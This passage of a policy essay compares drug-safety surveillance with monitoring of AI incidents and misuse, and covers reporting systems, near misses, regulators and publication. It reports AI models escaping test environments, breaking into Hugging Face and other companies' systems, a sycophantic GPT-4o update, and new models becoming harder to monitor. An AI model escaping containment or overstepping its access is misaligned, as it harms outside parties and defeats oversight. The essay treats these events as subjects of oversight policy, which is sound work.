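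WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from people who got free access to a chatbot in return for permission to publish what they wrote and the replies. Outsiders can study it without asking a provider, but people who accept such an offer are unlikely to be typical users.

Linking logs with outside records is harder still. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used a secure system to match ChatGPT use with data on people's jobs. The system released results only for groups of at least 100. A similar system could link conversations with hospital records if users agreed. Suppose it could publish nothing until 100 participants had been admitted to hospital with psychosis. If that happens to 1 in 10,000 users a year, the study would need a million volunteers to report anything after one year.

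None of this works for a downloadable model unless somebody other than the developer keeps the logs. Companies often run such models on rented computers, and Stein and colleagues note that the business hosting the model may still receive data on its use. A regulator could send its queries to that business instead. For copies that people run on their own machines, there is not even a reliable count of users, since one download can serve a single hobbyist or an entire company. Surveys can provide a rough estimate. To learn about serious harm, hospitals and poison centres would have to ask patients whether they had been using an AI system, and which one.

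## Intentional misuse and rare catastrophes

Someone who uses an AI model to defraud people will not report it to the model's developer. The victims may go to the police, but they have seen only a convincing email and can't tell that a model wrote it. Drug researchers faced the same problem with abused painkillers, and track abuse by combining sources that don't depend on the abuser coming forward. Voluntary reports also fail for rare catastrophes, because the usual methods need several similar cases before anyone investigates. Aviation and nuclear power are better guides than medicine for catastrophes of this kind.

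### Tracking abuse that people hide

People who abuse opioid painkillers such as oxycodone often buy them illegally and have good reason to hide it. RADARS, a US surveillance system, collects data on them from several sources. Poison centres record calls about people who took a drug to get high. Police record the medicines in new cases of diversion, the movement of legal medicines into illegal hands. Clinics ask people starting addiction treatment what they have abused in the past 30 days. A website, StreetRx, collects the prices buyers paid or heard of, and by 2016 RADARS was also monitoring the web, as *Postmarketing Analysis of Misuse, Abuse, and Diversion of Xtampza ER* describes.

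*Trends in Opioid Analgesic Abuse and Mortality in the United States* (Dart, Surratt and colleagues, 2015) followed six opioids through five RADARS programmes. The table gives cases per 100,000 people in a single quarter.

| Source | First figure | Highest figure | End of 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | 0.20 (2003) | 0.56 (2010) | 0.35 |
| Police diversion cases | 1.5 (2002) | 2.9 (2012) | 2.5 |
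| Methadone clinics | 1.6 (2005) | 7.3 (2010) | 3.5 |
| Other treatment programmes | 1.5 (2008) | 3.8 (2011) | 2.8 |
| Survey of college students | 0.14 (2008) | 0.35 (2013) | 0.35 |

Four of the five sources peaked within about two years of each other. That agreement is much better evidence than a fall in any one source, because a cut in police budgets, for example, would reduce the number of diversion cases but not calls to poison centres. Poison centres can also report electronically in real time, whereas official death statistics and federal monitoring reports came out years after the events, according to *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths*.

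The system could also test whether a safeguard worked. In 2010 the maker of OxyContin, a slow-release oxycodone tablet, made it harder to crush, snort or inject. Severtson, Ellis and colleagues (2016), in *Sustained Reduction of Diversion and Abuse*, compared the year before the change with the spring of 2015. Abuse cases at poison centres had fallen by 75%, police cases by 89%, and reports from the two kinds of treatment programme by 83% and 54%. For other opioids, the same four measures fell by only 7% to 33%. Doctors were prescribing less OxyContin by 2015, but abuse per prescription had fallen too. In the first year, the new tablet sold on the street for 36% less than the old one. Abuse did not return to its old level, even though internet forums offered 32 workable ways around the new design.

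However, a safeguard can push people towards something worse. Dart and colleagues found that heroin deaths, which had been flat since 2002, rose every year from 2011 to 2013. RADARS concentrates on prescription drugs, so they had to get much of their heroin data elsewhere. Opana ER, another slow-release opioid, is a clearer case. Its maker added a coating in 2012 to stop people snorting it, and users began injecting it instead. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA requests first opioid removal from market after abuse sparks HIV outbreak* links this to the largest HIV outbreak in Indiana's history. In 2017 the FDA asked the company to withdraw the product after reviewing all the available post-approval data, according to *FDA Requests Removal of Opana ER for Risks Related to Abuse*. An AI provider that blocks one kind of misuse should therefore check what its users do next, including whether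 they move to another company's model.

### The diarrhoea medicine that caused heart problems

Loperamide, sold as Imodium, is a safe diarrhoea medicine at normal doses. Very high doses can produce a high or ease opioid withdrawal, but they can also stop the heart. FDA (2016) found only 48 reports of serious heart problems in the 39 years since the drug's approval, ten of them fatal. Calls to poison centres about deliberate overuse had been rising since 2006, and especially since 2010, while calls about a similar prescription-only medicine had not risen in the same way. FDA did not issue its warning until June 2016, although this information was available earlier.

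Doctors missed some cases because standard drug tests for opioids don't detect loperamide. A laboratory finds it only if someone asks for a specific test for it. Fraud investigators have much the same problem with AI, since an ordinary case file wouldn't show that a model wrote the scam emails.

Total counts would have hidden the problem even at the poison centres. *Loperamide cases reported to United States poison centers, 2010–2022* (Patel, Rine et al., 2023) found that the overall rate of loperamide cases fell between 2010 and 2015 while the rate of serious cases rose from 0.03 to 0.05 per 100,000 people. Nearly half of the cases involved children under six, who rarely came to much harm. Abuse accounted for about 8% of all cases, 38% of serious cases and 33 of the 59 deaths. An AI provider should likewise count deliberate misuse separately from accidents, or thousands of harmless mistakes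 will hide it.

The serious rate reached 0.11 in 2017 and fell to 0.04 by 2022. FDA (2018) announced that it was working with manufacturers to limit the number of doses in a package, and the limits may well have helped. Some of the peak may also be stimulated reporting, because doctors knew what to look for after the 2016 warning.

### Sources for AI misuse

Each of the drug sources has a plausible counterpart for AI, although nobody has yet combined them into a system like RADARS.

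| Drug source | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Poison centres | Bank fraud desks, cyber emergency teams, victims' helplines | Victims rarely know that a model was involved |
| Police diversion cases | Chat histories on seized devices, court files | Few cases, and often years late |
| Treatment admissions | Confidential interviews with convicted fraudsters, anonymous surveys | People may lie, and those who got caught may be unusual |
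| Street prices | Prices on criminal forums for stolen accounts or models without safeguards | Sellers exaggerate and cheat each other |
| Web monitoring | Public posts about ways around safeguards | People discuss methods that they never use |
| Prescriptions dispensed | Providers' counts of use by product and version | No counts for models that people run themselves |

Banks are a good place to start collecting reports. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. A bank's fraud form could ask whether the customer suspects AI was used and let them attach the original message or recording. Investigators could then send samples to the kind of identification service that would have helped DseWiki's moderator, so the victim would not need to know anything about the model.

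The choice of denominator matters as much for misuse as for accidents. *Abuse and Diversion of Immediate Release Opioid Analgesics* (Iwanicki, Severtson and colleagues, 2016) compared fast-acting opioids with slow-release ones. In late 2015, poison centres recorded 4.6 times as many abuse cases per head of population for the fast-acting kind, but 2.8 times as many per prescription for the slow-release kind. The per-head rate shows which kind accounts for most of the abuse, while the per-prescription rate shows which kind more often leads to abuse when prescribed. Similarly, a popular chatbot could account for most AI fraud even if a little-used model with no safeguards is far more dangerous per conversation.

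Good sources can also show where people who misuse a product get it. *Pharmacovigilance Signals of the Opioid Epidemic over 10 Years* cites work in which 73% of diverted methadone was in tablets, which usually come from pharmacies rather than addiction clinics. For AI, the equivalent would be learning whether criminals mostly use the provider's own app, a business customer's product or stolen accounts.

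RADARS is also a possible model for funding such a system. Denver's public hospital authority owns it, and drug companies subscribe because they need the data for their reports to the FDA. Dart and colleagues state that subscribers had no part in their analysis. An AI version could work the same way if companies could not cancel their subscriptions whenever they disliked a result.

### What providers can see for themselves

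Unlike drug companies, AI providers can read what a wrongdoer asked for. Suppose the people behind a political influence campaign use a chatbot to forge leaked documents, write articles under the names of invented journalists and post comments on social media. The provider can find the requests in its logs, ban the accounts and trace where the material ended up.

Voluntary reporting would probably not reveal the model's role, because editors would see only a journalist's name on an article. Any account the provider publishes of such a campaign should also cover what happened outside the chats. Officials might have to deny the forgeries while hardly anyone read the comments, and a count of banned accounts alone would not show this difference.

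Still, a provider's list of bans is a better record of enforcement than of how much misuse occurs. Bans can rise because misuse has grown or because the company has hired more investigators. The list omits operators who escaped notice, and the company decides which cases to publish. It also covers only the company's own products. Someone banned from ChatGPT can move to a rival or download a model that nobody monitors, just as some OxyContin users moved to other opioids. Finding those cases requires outside sources, and comparing these with the provider's list by capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of how many cases the list missed.

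### When the first case is one too many

The drug safety criteria of Evans and colleagues require at least three reports. If an AI system caused a catastrophe once every ten years on average, collecting three reports would take about 30 years. Ten years without a catastrophe would not be very reassuring either, because by the rule of three they are compatible with a true rate as high as three per decade.

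Safety specialists study near misses because they are far more common than catastrophes. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event.

Suppose a dangerous action by an AI agent has to get past three safeguards, and each one fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent and agents attempt such actions 100,000 times a year, then

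past two safeguards: 100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10 a year

past all three: 100,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 0.1 a year

A company that recorded only disasters would expect to wait ten years for its first one. If it recorded each time an agent got past two of the three safeguards, it would have about ten cases to study in the first year. But if one flaw can defeat all three safeguards at once, the second estimate is far too optimistic. Investigators need to know why each safeguard failed as well as how often.

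We also learn little from near misses about disasters with entirely different causes. A thousand reports of agents straying outside their test environments might reveal nothing about a criminal who uses a model to design a pathogen. The closest equivalent of a near miss for that harm would be a case in which someone almost got usable help, and the provider's logs are a better place to look for such cases than any report form.

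Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted system for monitoring AI near misses, although other high-risk industries routinely use near misses to detect problems. Such a system should collect events like the earlier escapes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the Hugging Face incident.

### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

AI policy proposals mention the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) more often than any other model. It began in 1975 and has received more than 2 million reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, so it handed the system to NASA, which has no power over them.

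Suppose a pilot misunderstands an instruction and climbs through another aircraft's altitude, but nobody is hurt, and the pilot sends NASA a report. An analyst reads it and may phone the pilot with questions, then removes the pilot's name and sends back a dated slip as proof that the pilot filed the report. NASA adds the anonymous account to a public database and alerts the industry if it sees a hazard. With certain exceptions, the FAA cannot use the report against the pilot.

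If a pilot reports a mistake within ten days, the FAA can still record a violation if it learns of the mistake from radar, but it normally waives the fine or suspension. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots with a recent violation on record.

Wei and Heim credit the system's success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. But only 23 of about 800 companies joined a similar system for American railways, also run by NASA, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. An independent receiver is therefore not enough if companies can choose not to take part.

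AI companies might also decline to take part. Wei and Heim point out that these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has hardly any unions. Working closely with industry could make the regulator too friendly to the companies it supervises.

Confidentiality would also be harder to protect than in aviation, where a report about "a captain at a mid-sized airport" could come from thousands of people. Only a handful of companies could be the source of a report about "an unreleased model that escaped its test environment," and colleagues might easily guess who wrote it. The receiver might have to delay some accounts or merge several into one before publishing them.

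### Aviation, nuclear power or cybersecurity

Wei and Heim compare reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They do not rank the industries or choose one as the best model for AI, but their comparison shows that the three most promising models solve different problems.

| | Aviation (ASRS) | Nuclear power | Cybersecurity |
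|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual employees | Plant operators, then governments to each other | Companies, to regulators and to each other |
| What makes them report | Confidentiality and limited immunity | Law | Law, and useful warnings in return |
| Main strength | Reveals honest mistakes | Covers hazards before they do harm | Built for deliberate attackers |
| Main weakness for AI | Companies may not join | Assumes a few known sites | Overlapping rules |

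Nuclear power is the best starting point for monitoring catastrophic risks. Its operators must take part, and their reports can cover hazardous conditions as well as accidents. The most advanced AI models also come from a few companies, which a regulator could supervise individually. The International Atomic Energy Agency adds an international level, with separate reporting systems for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the one for power plants, so minor events are handled nationally and only important ones are shared with other countries. The comparison fails for downloadable models because, unlike reactors, they can be easily copied and passed on.

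Cybersecurity is a better model than drug safety for monitoring misuse. Its specialists expect an intelligent opponent to read whatever they publish, so they often share details of a weakness privately until someone has fixed it. Companies also warn each other through information-sharing centres, which AI providers could use to pass on the methods of a fraudster one of them has banned. The main mistake to avoid is fragmented reporting. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal reporting requirements from 22 American agencies, some of them duplicates. A single contact point would help, like the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of incidents ranging from chemical spills to suspicious boats and forwards them to the right agency.

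Pesticides are also a useful comparison, because farm workers, doctors, poison centres and state agencies each see part of the harm. Knowledge of AI misuse is similarly scattered, and no single reporting channel would reach everyone who has it.

Aviation's methods are most useful inside AI companies, where an engineer who accidentally gave an agent too much access is in much the same position as the pilot who climbed too high. Fraudsters misuse AI deliberately and will not report themselves, even if promised confidentiality.

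### Learning and punishment

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability well, because the two goals require opposite designs. People describe their mistakes more openly if nobody will punish them, but a regulator that wants to hold someone responsible needs names and evidence. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not demand the reports. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, which leaves investigators with less evidence. Wei and Heim therefore suggest a separate system for each goal.

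The obvious objection is that immunity can protect negligence. A company could report the same escape every quarter, fix nothing and point to its reports as proof of good faith. The comparison with pilots is also too generous to companies. Pilots are on board the aircraft, so they have a strong reason to be careful even with immunity. An AI company's managers may risk only fines and lawsuits from their model, and immunity would remove those.

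Experience in other industries supports this worry. When American rules on vehicle defects were vague, carmakers gave investigators confusing answers and denied that defects existed, and one later recalled vehicles for faults it had denied. Penalties and public exposure can also change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average in states that required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted companies from reporting if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed this loophole.

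The objection is a good reason to limit immunity, but not to abandon it. Protection should mainly cover the employee who reports, and it should apply to the contents of the report, not the conduct it describes. A regulator that finds the same facts in server logs should remain free to act on them. Companies should still have to report grave harms and escapes that affect outsiders, and should be penalized if they don't. They could have some protection for a harmless near miss the first time, but should lose it if the same fault recurs because they did nothing.

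The independent receiver also needs a way to warn of imminent danger. If an engineer reports that a model is about to gain access to a power grid, the receiver cannot just remove the engineer's name and hold the account for next month's bulletin. The rules should specify in advance which imminent dangers the receiver must pass to the regulator, so that engineers know what they can report in confidence.

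## Acting on a finding and telling others

Drug regulators usually take about half a year to decide what to do about a suspected safety problem, and they publish the result. An AI provider can change its model the same day it finds a problem, but it mostly decides alone whether to do so, and outsiders may never learn what it found.

### From signal to recommendation

Suppose the jaundice reports about the Danish patient's migraine medicine now look unusual to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). Under EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), its staff first read the reports and validate the signal if the evidence justifies further analysis.

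The signal then goes to a rapporteur, the member of EMA's risk assessment committee who is responsible for that medicine. The rapporteur has 30 days to decide whether the full committee should discuss the signal. The rapporteur may decide against a discussion if, for example, regulators have already reviewed the question and the new reports add little.

At its next meeting the committee ranks the signal, mainly by how much harm it could do, and may widen the inquiry to similar medicines. The company normally gets two months to send all its relevant data, including trial results, and the committee takes two more to assess them. If one round of questions is enough, the committee makes its recommendation five or six months after the signal is validated. But if a study suddenly shows too many deaths, the company must notify regulators within three working days, and they can discuss action before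 the committee meets.

The committee can leave things as they are, ask for more data or have the company sponsor a new study. It can also tell the company to add a warning to the leaflet, write to doctors or produce training materials, and it can call for an inspection. In the most serious cases it recommends a formal review, after which regulators may restrict, suspend or withdraw the medicine. According to its *Signal management* page, the European Medicines Agency plans to revise the guideline because a 2025 regulation changed companies' own duties to look for signals.

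Most signals that get this far lead to action. Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues (2018), in *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update*, followed 300 signals that the committee considered between 2012 and 2016. Ninety-four moved to another procedure. Of the 172 that the researchers could analyse, 101 led to new product information and 71 to no action. Spontaneous reports were the only evidence for 43% of the 101.

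The committee changed the product information much more often when a signal had a plausible mechanism (74 of 102 signals, or 73%) than when it did not (27 of 70, or 39%). It rejected a suspected link between two arthritis drugs and brain tumours partly because the drugs' molecules are probably too big to enter the brain. A statistical excess of reports made no clear difference to how often the committee made a change (56% with an excess, 60% without). The formulas used to detect an excess seem to have little influence on the decision once experts have read the reports. For an AI fault, a provider could often test a mechanism within a day by replaying the conversation with and without a suspect line in the system prompt.

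### The record on withdrawals

Regulators have often withdrawn medicines without strong studies. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the best available evidence for 330 of the 462 withdrawals (71%) was case reports, a category that also includes somewhat stronger case-control studies. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33. The share based on case reports fell from 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% of those launched from 2000 to 2008, though the later group has only 26 drugs.

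The median time from the first published report of the reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs it was at least 15. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years. That figure probably understates the delay for recent drugs, because a drug launched in 2000 could enter the study only if some country had withdrawn it by 2014. Doctors now publish the first cases sooner after launch, but regulators have not consistently acted sooner after publication.

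Countries also disagreed about which products to withdraw. Only 43 of the 462 products were withdrawn worldwide, while 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Some of this variation may reflect differences in patients or in the alternative treatments available, but patients in countries with weak regulators probably stayed exposed for longer. Onakpoya and colleagues studied only medicines that at least one country withdrew, so their figures do not show how often regulators kept a medicine on sale despite similar reports, or how many withdrawals were mistakes.

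### Whether warnings change what people do

Regulators usually try a warning before withdrawing a drug, but warnings have a mixed record. In 1998 the FDA strengthened its warning about cisapride, a heartburn medicine that could dangerously disturb the heart's rhythm in patients who had certain illnesses or took certain other drugs. Smalley, Shatin and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2000 that the share of users who should not have been taking it fell by only about two percentage points at each of three sites, from 60% to 58% at the worst site. The manufacturer ended general sales in the United States that year.

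Warnings against giving aspirin to children with flu or chickenpox worked much better. Belay, Bresee and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1999 that US cases of Reye's syndrome, which damages the liver and brain, fell from a peak of 555 in a year to no more than 36 a year from 1987. Much of the difference is probably because parents only had to choose a different fever medicine, whereas doctors prescribing cisapride had to check each patient's illnesses and other drugs.

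In 2012, Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA drug warnings. Warnings about one group of patients often reduced the drug's use in other groups too. Recommendations for more frequent patient testing led to only small, brief increases in testing.

An AI provider can rely less on warnings because it can build restrictions into the product. With a leaflet, a drug company can only warn doctors against combining two drugs, but an AI provider can make its chatbot ask for a child's age before giving any dose. A line at the bottom of the screen saying that the chatbot makes mistakes is more like the cisapride warning, and providers should not expect much from it.

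### What an AI provider can do

| Drug action | AI counterpart | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the leaflet | Notice in the app and in the model's documentation | People using another company's app may never see it |
| Letter to doctors | Direct message to businesses that use the model | They may not know which of their users it concerns |
| Restriction to certain patients | Access limits by age, purpose or verified identity | People can lie or move to another model |
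| Lower dose or smaller pack | Limits on session length or an agent's permissions | Hinders harmless users as well |
| New formula | Changed safeguards, system prompt or training | May introduce a new fault |
| No close equivalent | Rollback to an earlier version | The earlier version may have the same fault |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Taking the model offline | Does not reach downloaded copies |

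A provider that runs the model itself can do most of these things in hours, everywhere at once. Because a rollback is quick and easy to undo, a provider can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a drug withdrawal would require. But removing a version can disrupt businesses that have built products around it and upset some users who have become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored the old model for paying users within days.

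None of this works for a model whose weights, the parameters needed to run it, are openly available. The company can delete the file and ask hosting businesses to stop offering the model, but copies on private machines will keep working. Unlike recalled tablets left in a bathroom cabinet, those copies do not expire. In September 2026 a Commission spokesperson said that the EU can restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For published weights, a recall could do little more than stop further official downloads. A company that plans to publish weights could first run the model on its own servers for a few months to find the more common faults while it can still fix them.

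### How OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the overly agreeable GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April 2025. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected users to find the change subtle. Dai and colleagues recount that users first complained that the new version was annoying and full of bugs. Then people began to test it. Some noticed that it had become worse at quantitative tasks, and others gave it flat-earth theories or monologues by unsavoury fictional characters and posted the replies.

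OpenAI says its staff changed the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI was right not to wait for a causality assessment, because a better version was available and going back to it had few drawbacks. OpenAI later promised to announce even subtle updates.

Harms that developed more gradually with the same model drew a slower response. Reddit posts about emotional reliance on ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024. OpenAI published research on emotional use ten months after the rise began, and estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning 17 months after it began. Some delay was reasonable, because the rise in posts did not prove that anyone was being harmed. Dependence that grows over months of ordinary conversations also gives users no striking screenshot to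 share, and it may be hard to fix quickly because there may be no earlier version without the problem.

Providers therefore need a way to act on patterns that have caused no public outcry. An AI help desk that settled complaints one at a time, as American banks do with those forwarded by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, could apologise to 40 parents for wrong doses without fixing the fault that caused them. Somebody has to read the complaints together, as VAERS staff do.

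Under the scheme Dai and colleagues propose, a hospital that finds its AI scribe making mistakes with medication schedules could warn its doctors and tell the developer. A provider could commit in writing, for example, that if wrong doses for children double in the weekly log sample, it will restore the previous version within a day and investigate afterwards. Managers would find it harder to explain away a result if they had agreed beforehand what it would mean.

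### Regular reviews of the whole record

Some harms never trigger an alert, so drug companies must also review all the evidence at regular intervals. In the EU they do this in periodic safety update reports, by default every six months for the first two years on the market, yearly for the next two, and every three years after that. Regulators set other dates for many ingredients. The company estimates how many patients have taken the medicine, lists the signals it has examined, including those it rejected, and judges whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. The European Medicines Agency (2026) notes that the committee can act on the report directly, even by removing or restricting an approved use.

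The nearest AI equivalent is the Model Report, the safety report that signatories to the EU's Code file with the AI Office. Under Measure 7.6, they must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their argument that the model's risks are acceptable no longer holds. Such grounds can include serious incidents, near misses, new capabilities, or a change in how people use the model. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month.

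An update requires a full new risk assessment under Measure 1.2 of the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), from identifying the risks to deciding whether they are acceptable. Measure 1.3 also requires providers to re-examine their whole safety framework every year, or sooner if incidents involving their own "or similar models" suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, a rival with a similar model would have had reason to check its own framework. Drug regulators do much the same when they extend a signal to a whole class of medicines.

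The six-month interval is the same as for a new medicine, which suits products that change this fast. But the Code lets the provider judge whether a near miss undermines its argument, and since near misses don't have to be reported separately, the AI Office may not know that an update is due. Unlike drug companies' reports, Model Reports also don't have to estimate how many people used the product.

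### What to publish

EMA publishes its committee's agendas and recommendations, and a running list of every signal discussed, with links to the minutes. Doctors can therefore see when regulators looked into a suspicion about a medicine they prescribe and found too little evidence to act. When a leaflet has to change, EMA publishes the new wording in all the EU's official languages.

Open data also lets outsiders find problems. In May 2008 the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, reported that varenicline, a pill for quitting smoking, had drawn more reports of serious injury in the last quarter of 2007 than any other drug in the FDA's database. The reports included blackouts and seizures, and aviation officials promptly barred pilots from taking it. The FDA, which was already investigating suicidal thoughts among users, added its strongest warning in 2009. It removed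 that warning in 2016 after a trial of about 8,000 people found no significant increase in serious psychiatric effects. The institute was right to demand an investigation, but the number of reports had made the drug look more dangerous than it was.

VAERS data caused worse confusion. During the pandemic, campaigners added up the reports of people who had died after a COVID-19 vaccination and presented the total as deaths that the vaccines had caused. But health workers had to report any such death, whatever its cause. About 0.9% of Americans die in an ordinary year. Even if a vaccine were harmless, the number of deaths in the week after 100 million people received it would be about

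100,000,000 × 0.009 / 52 ≈ 17,000

Thousands of reported deaths are therefore evidence of danger only if they exceed the number expected by chance or share an unusual pattern. VAERS displays a disclaimer about this for visitors to accept before they search, but it plainly did not prevent the misuse.

People could easily make the same mistake with AI data. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 were typical, nearly 1,400 of them would have died by suicide in an average week without any influence from the chatbot. An agency that publishes reports of such deaths should print the expected number beside them and state which cases it has investigated.

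Current AI laws strongly favour secrecy. California exempts companies' incident reports from its public records law and will instead publish an anonymised annual summary from 2027. State officials may share the reports with the legislature and the federal government. Arnold and Llerena criticise other state provisions that restrict sharing what companies reveal about their internal use of AI, because the information could stay with an agency that has little power to act on it. In the EU, confidentiality rules protect what providers send to the AI Office, although Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows sharing with non-EU authorities that sign a confidentiality agreement.

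Companies have good reasons to keep some details private. A full account of how a model escaped could reveal trade secrets and help attackers if others have the same flaw. But Arnold and Llerena note that much of the best analysis of the Hugging Face breach came from people outside government, who asked how hard the test environment was to escape and whether OpenAI had seen earlier signs. A sensible compromise would be to publish the date, the model, the type of event and the harm within weeks, and the technical details once the flaw is fixed. The agency should also publish its decisions to take no action, as EMA does.

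### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies told the European Commission about their models' break-ins before the public knew, according to officials quoted by Foo (2026) on 31 July. Anthropic's Claude models had got into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the AI Office sent on 24 August. The Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on AI models. These channels could eventually bring it reports that don't depend on the provider. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission's main safety questions were how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access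 they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor use after release. A company that does not answer receives a second request and can then be fined.

In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found that the documents the two American companies volunteered were insufficient.

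By November the Commission was asking more specific questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The Next Web noted that a Commission spokesperson had already complained, after OpenAI's report on the German wiki, that incident reports must be precise about the measures a company intends to take.

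On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The companies could argue that the Act exempts research, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

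If the investigations open on that schedule, five or six months will have passed since the Hugging Face breach became public. EMA's committee can usually assess a drug signal and recommend action in that time. One reason for the difference is that the AI Office had to ask the companies how many incidents there had been, whereas EMA starts with the reports already in its own database. The AI Office should also ask how many test runs those incidents came from, because three break-ins in a hundred runs would be far more alarming than three in a million.
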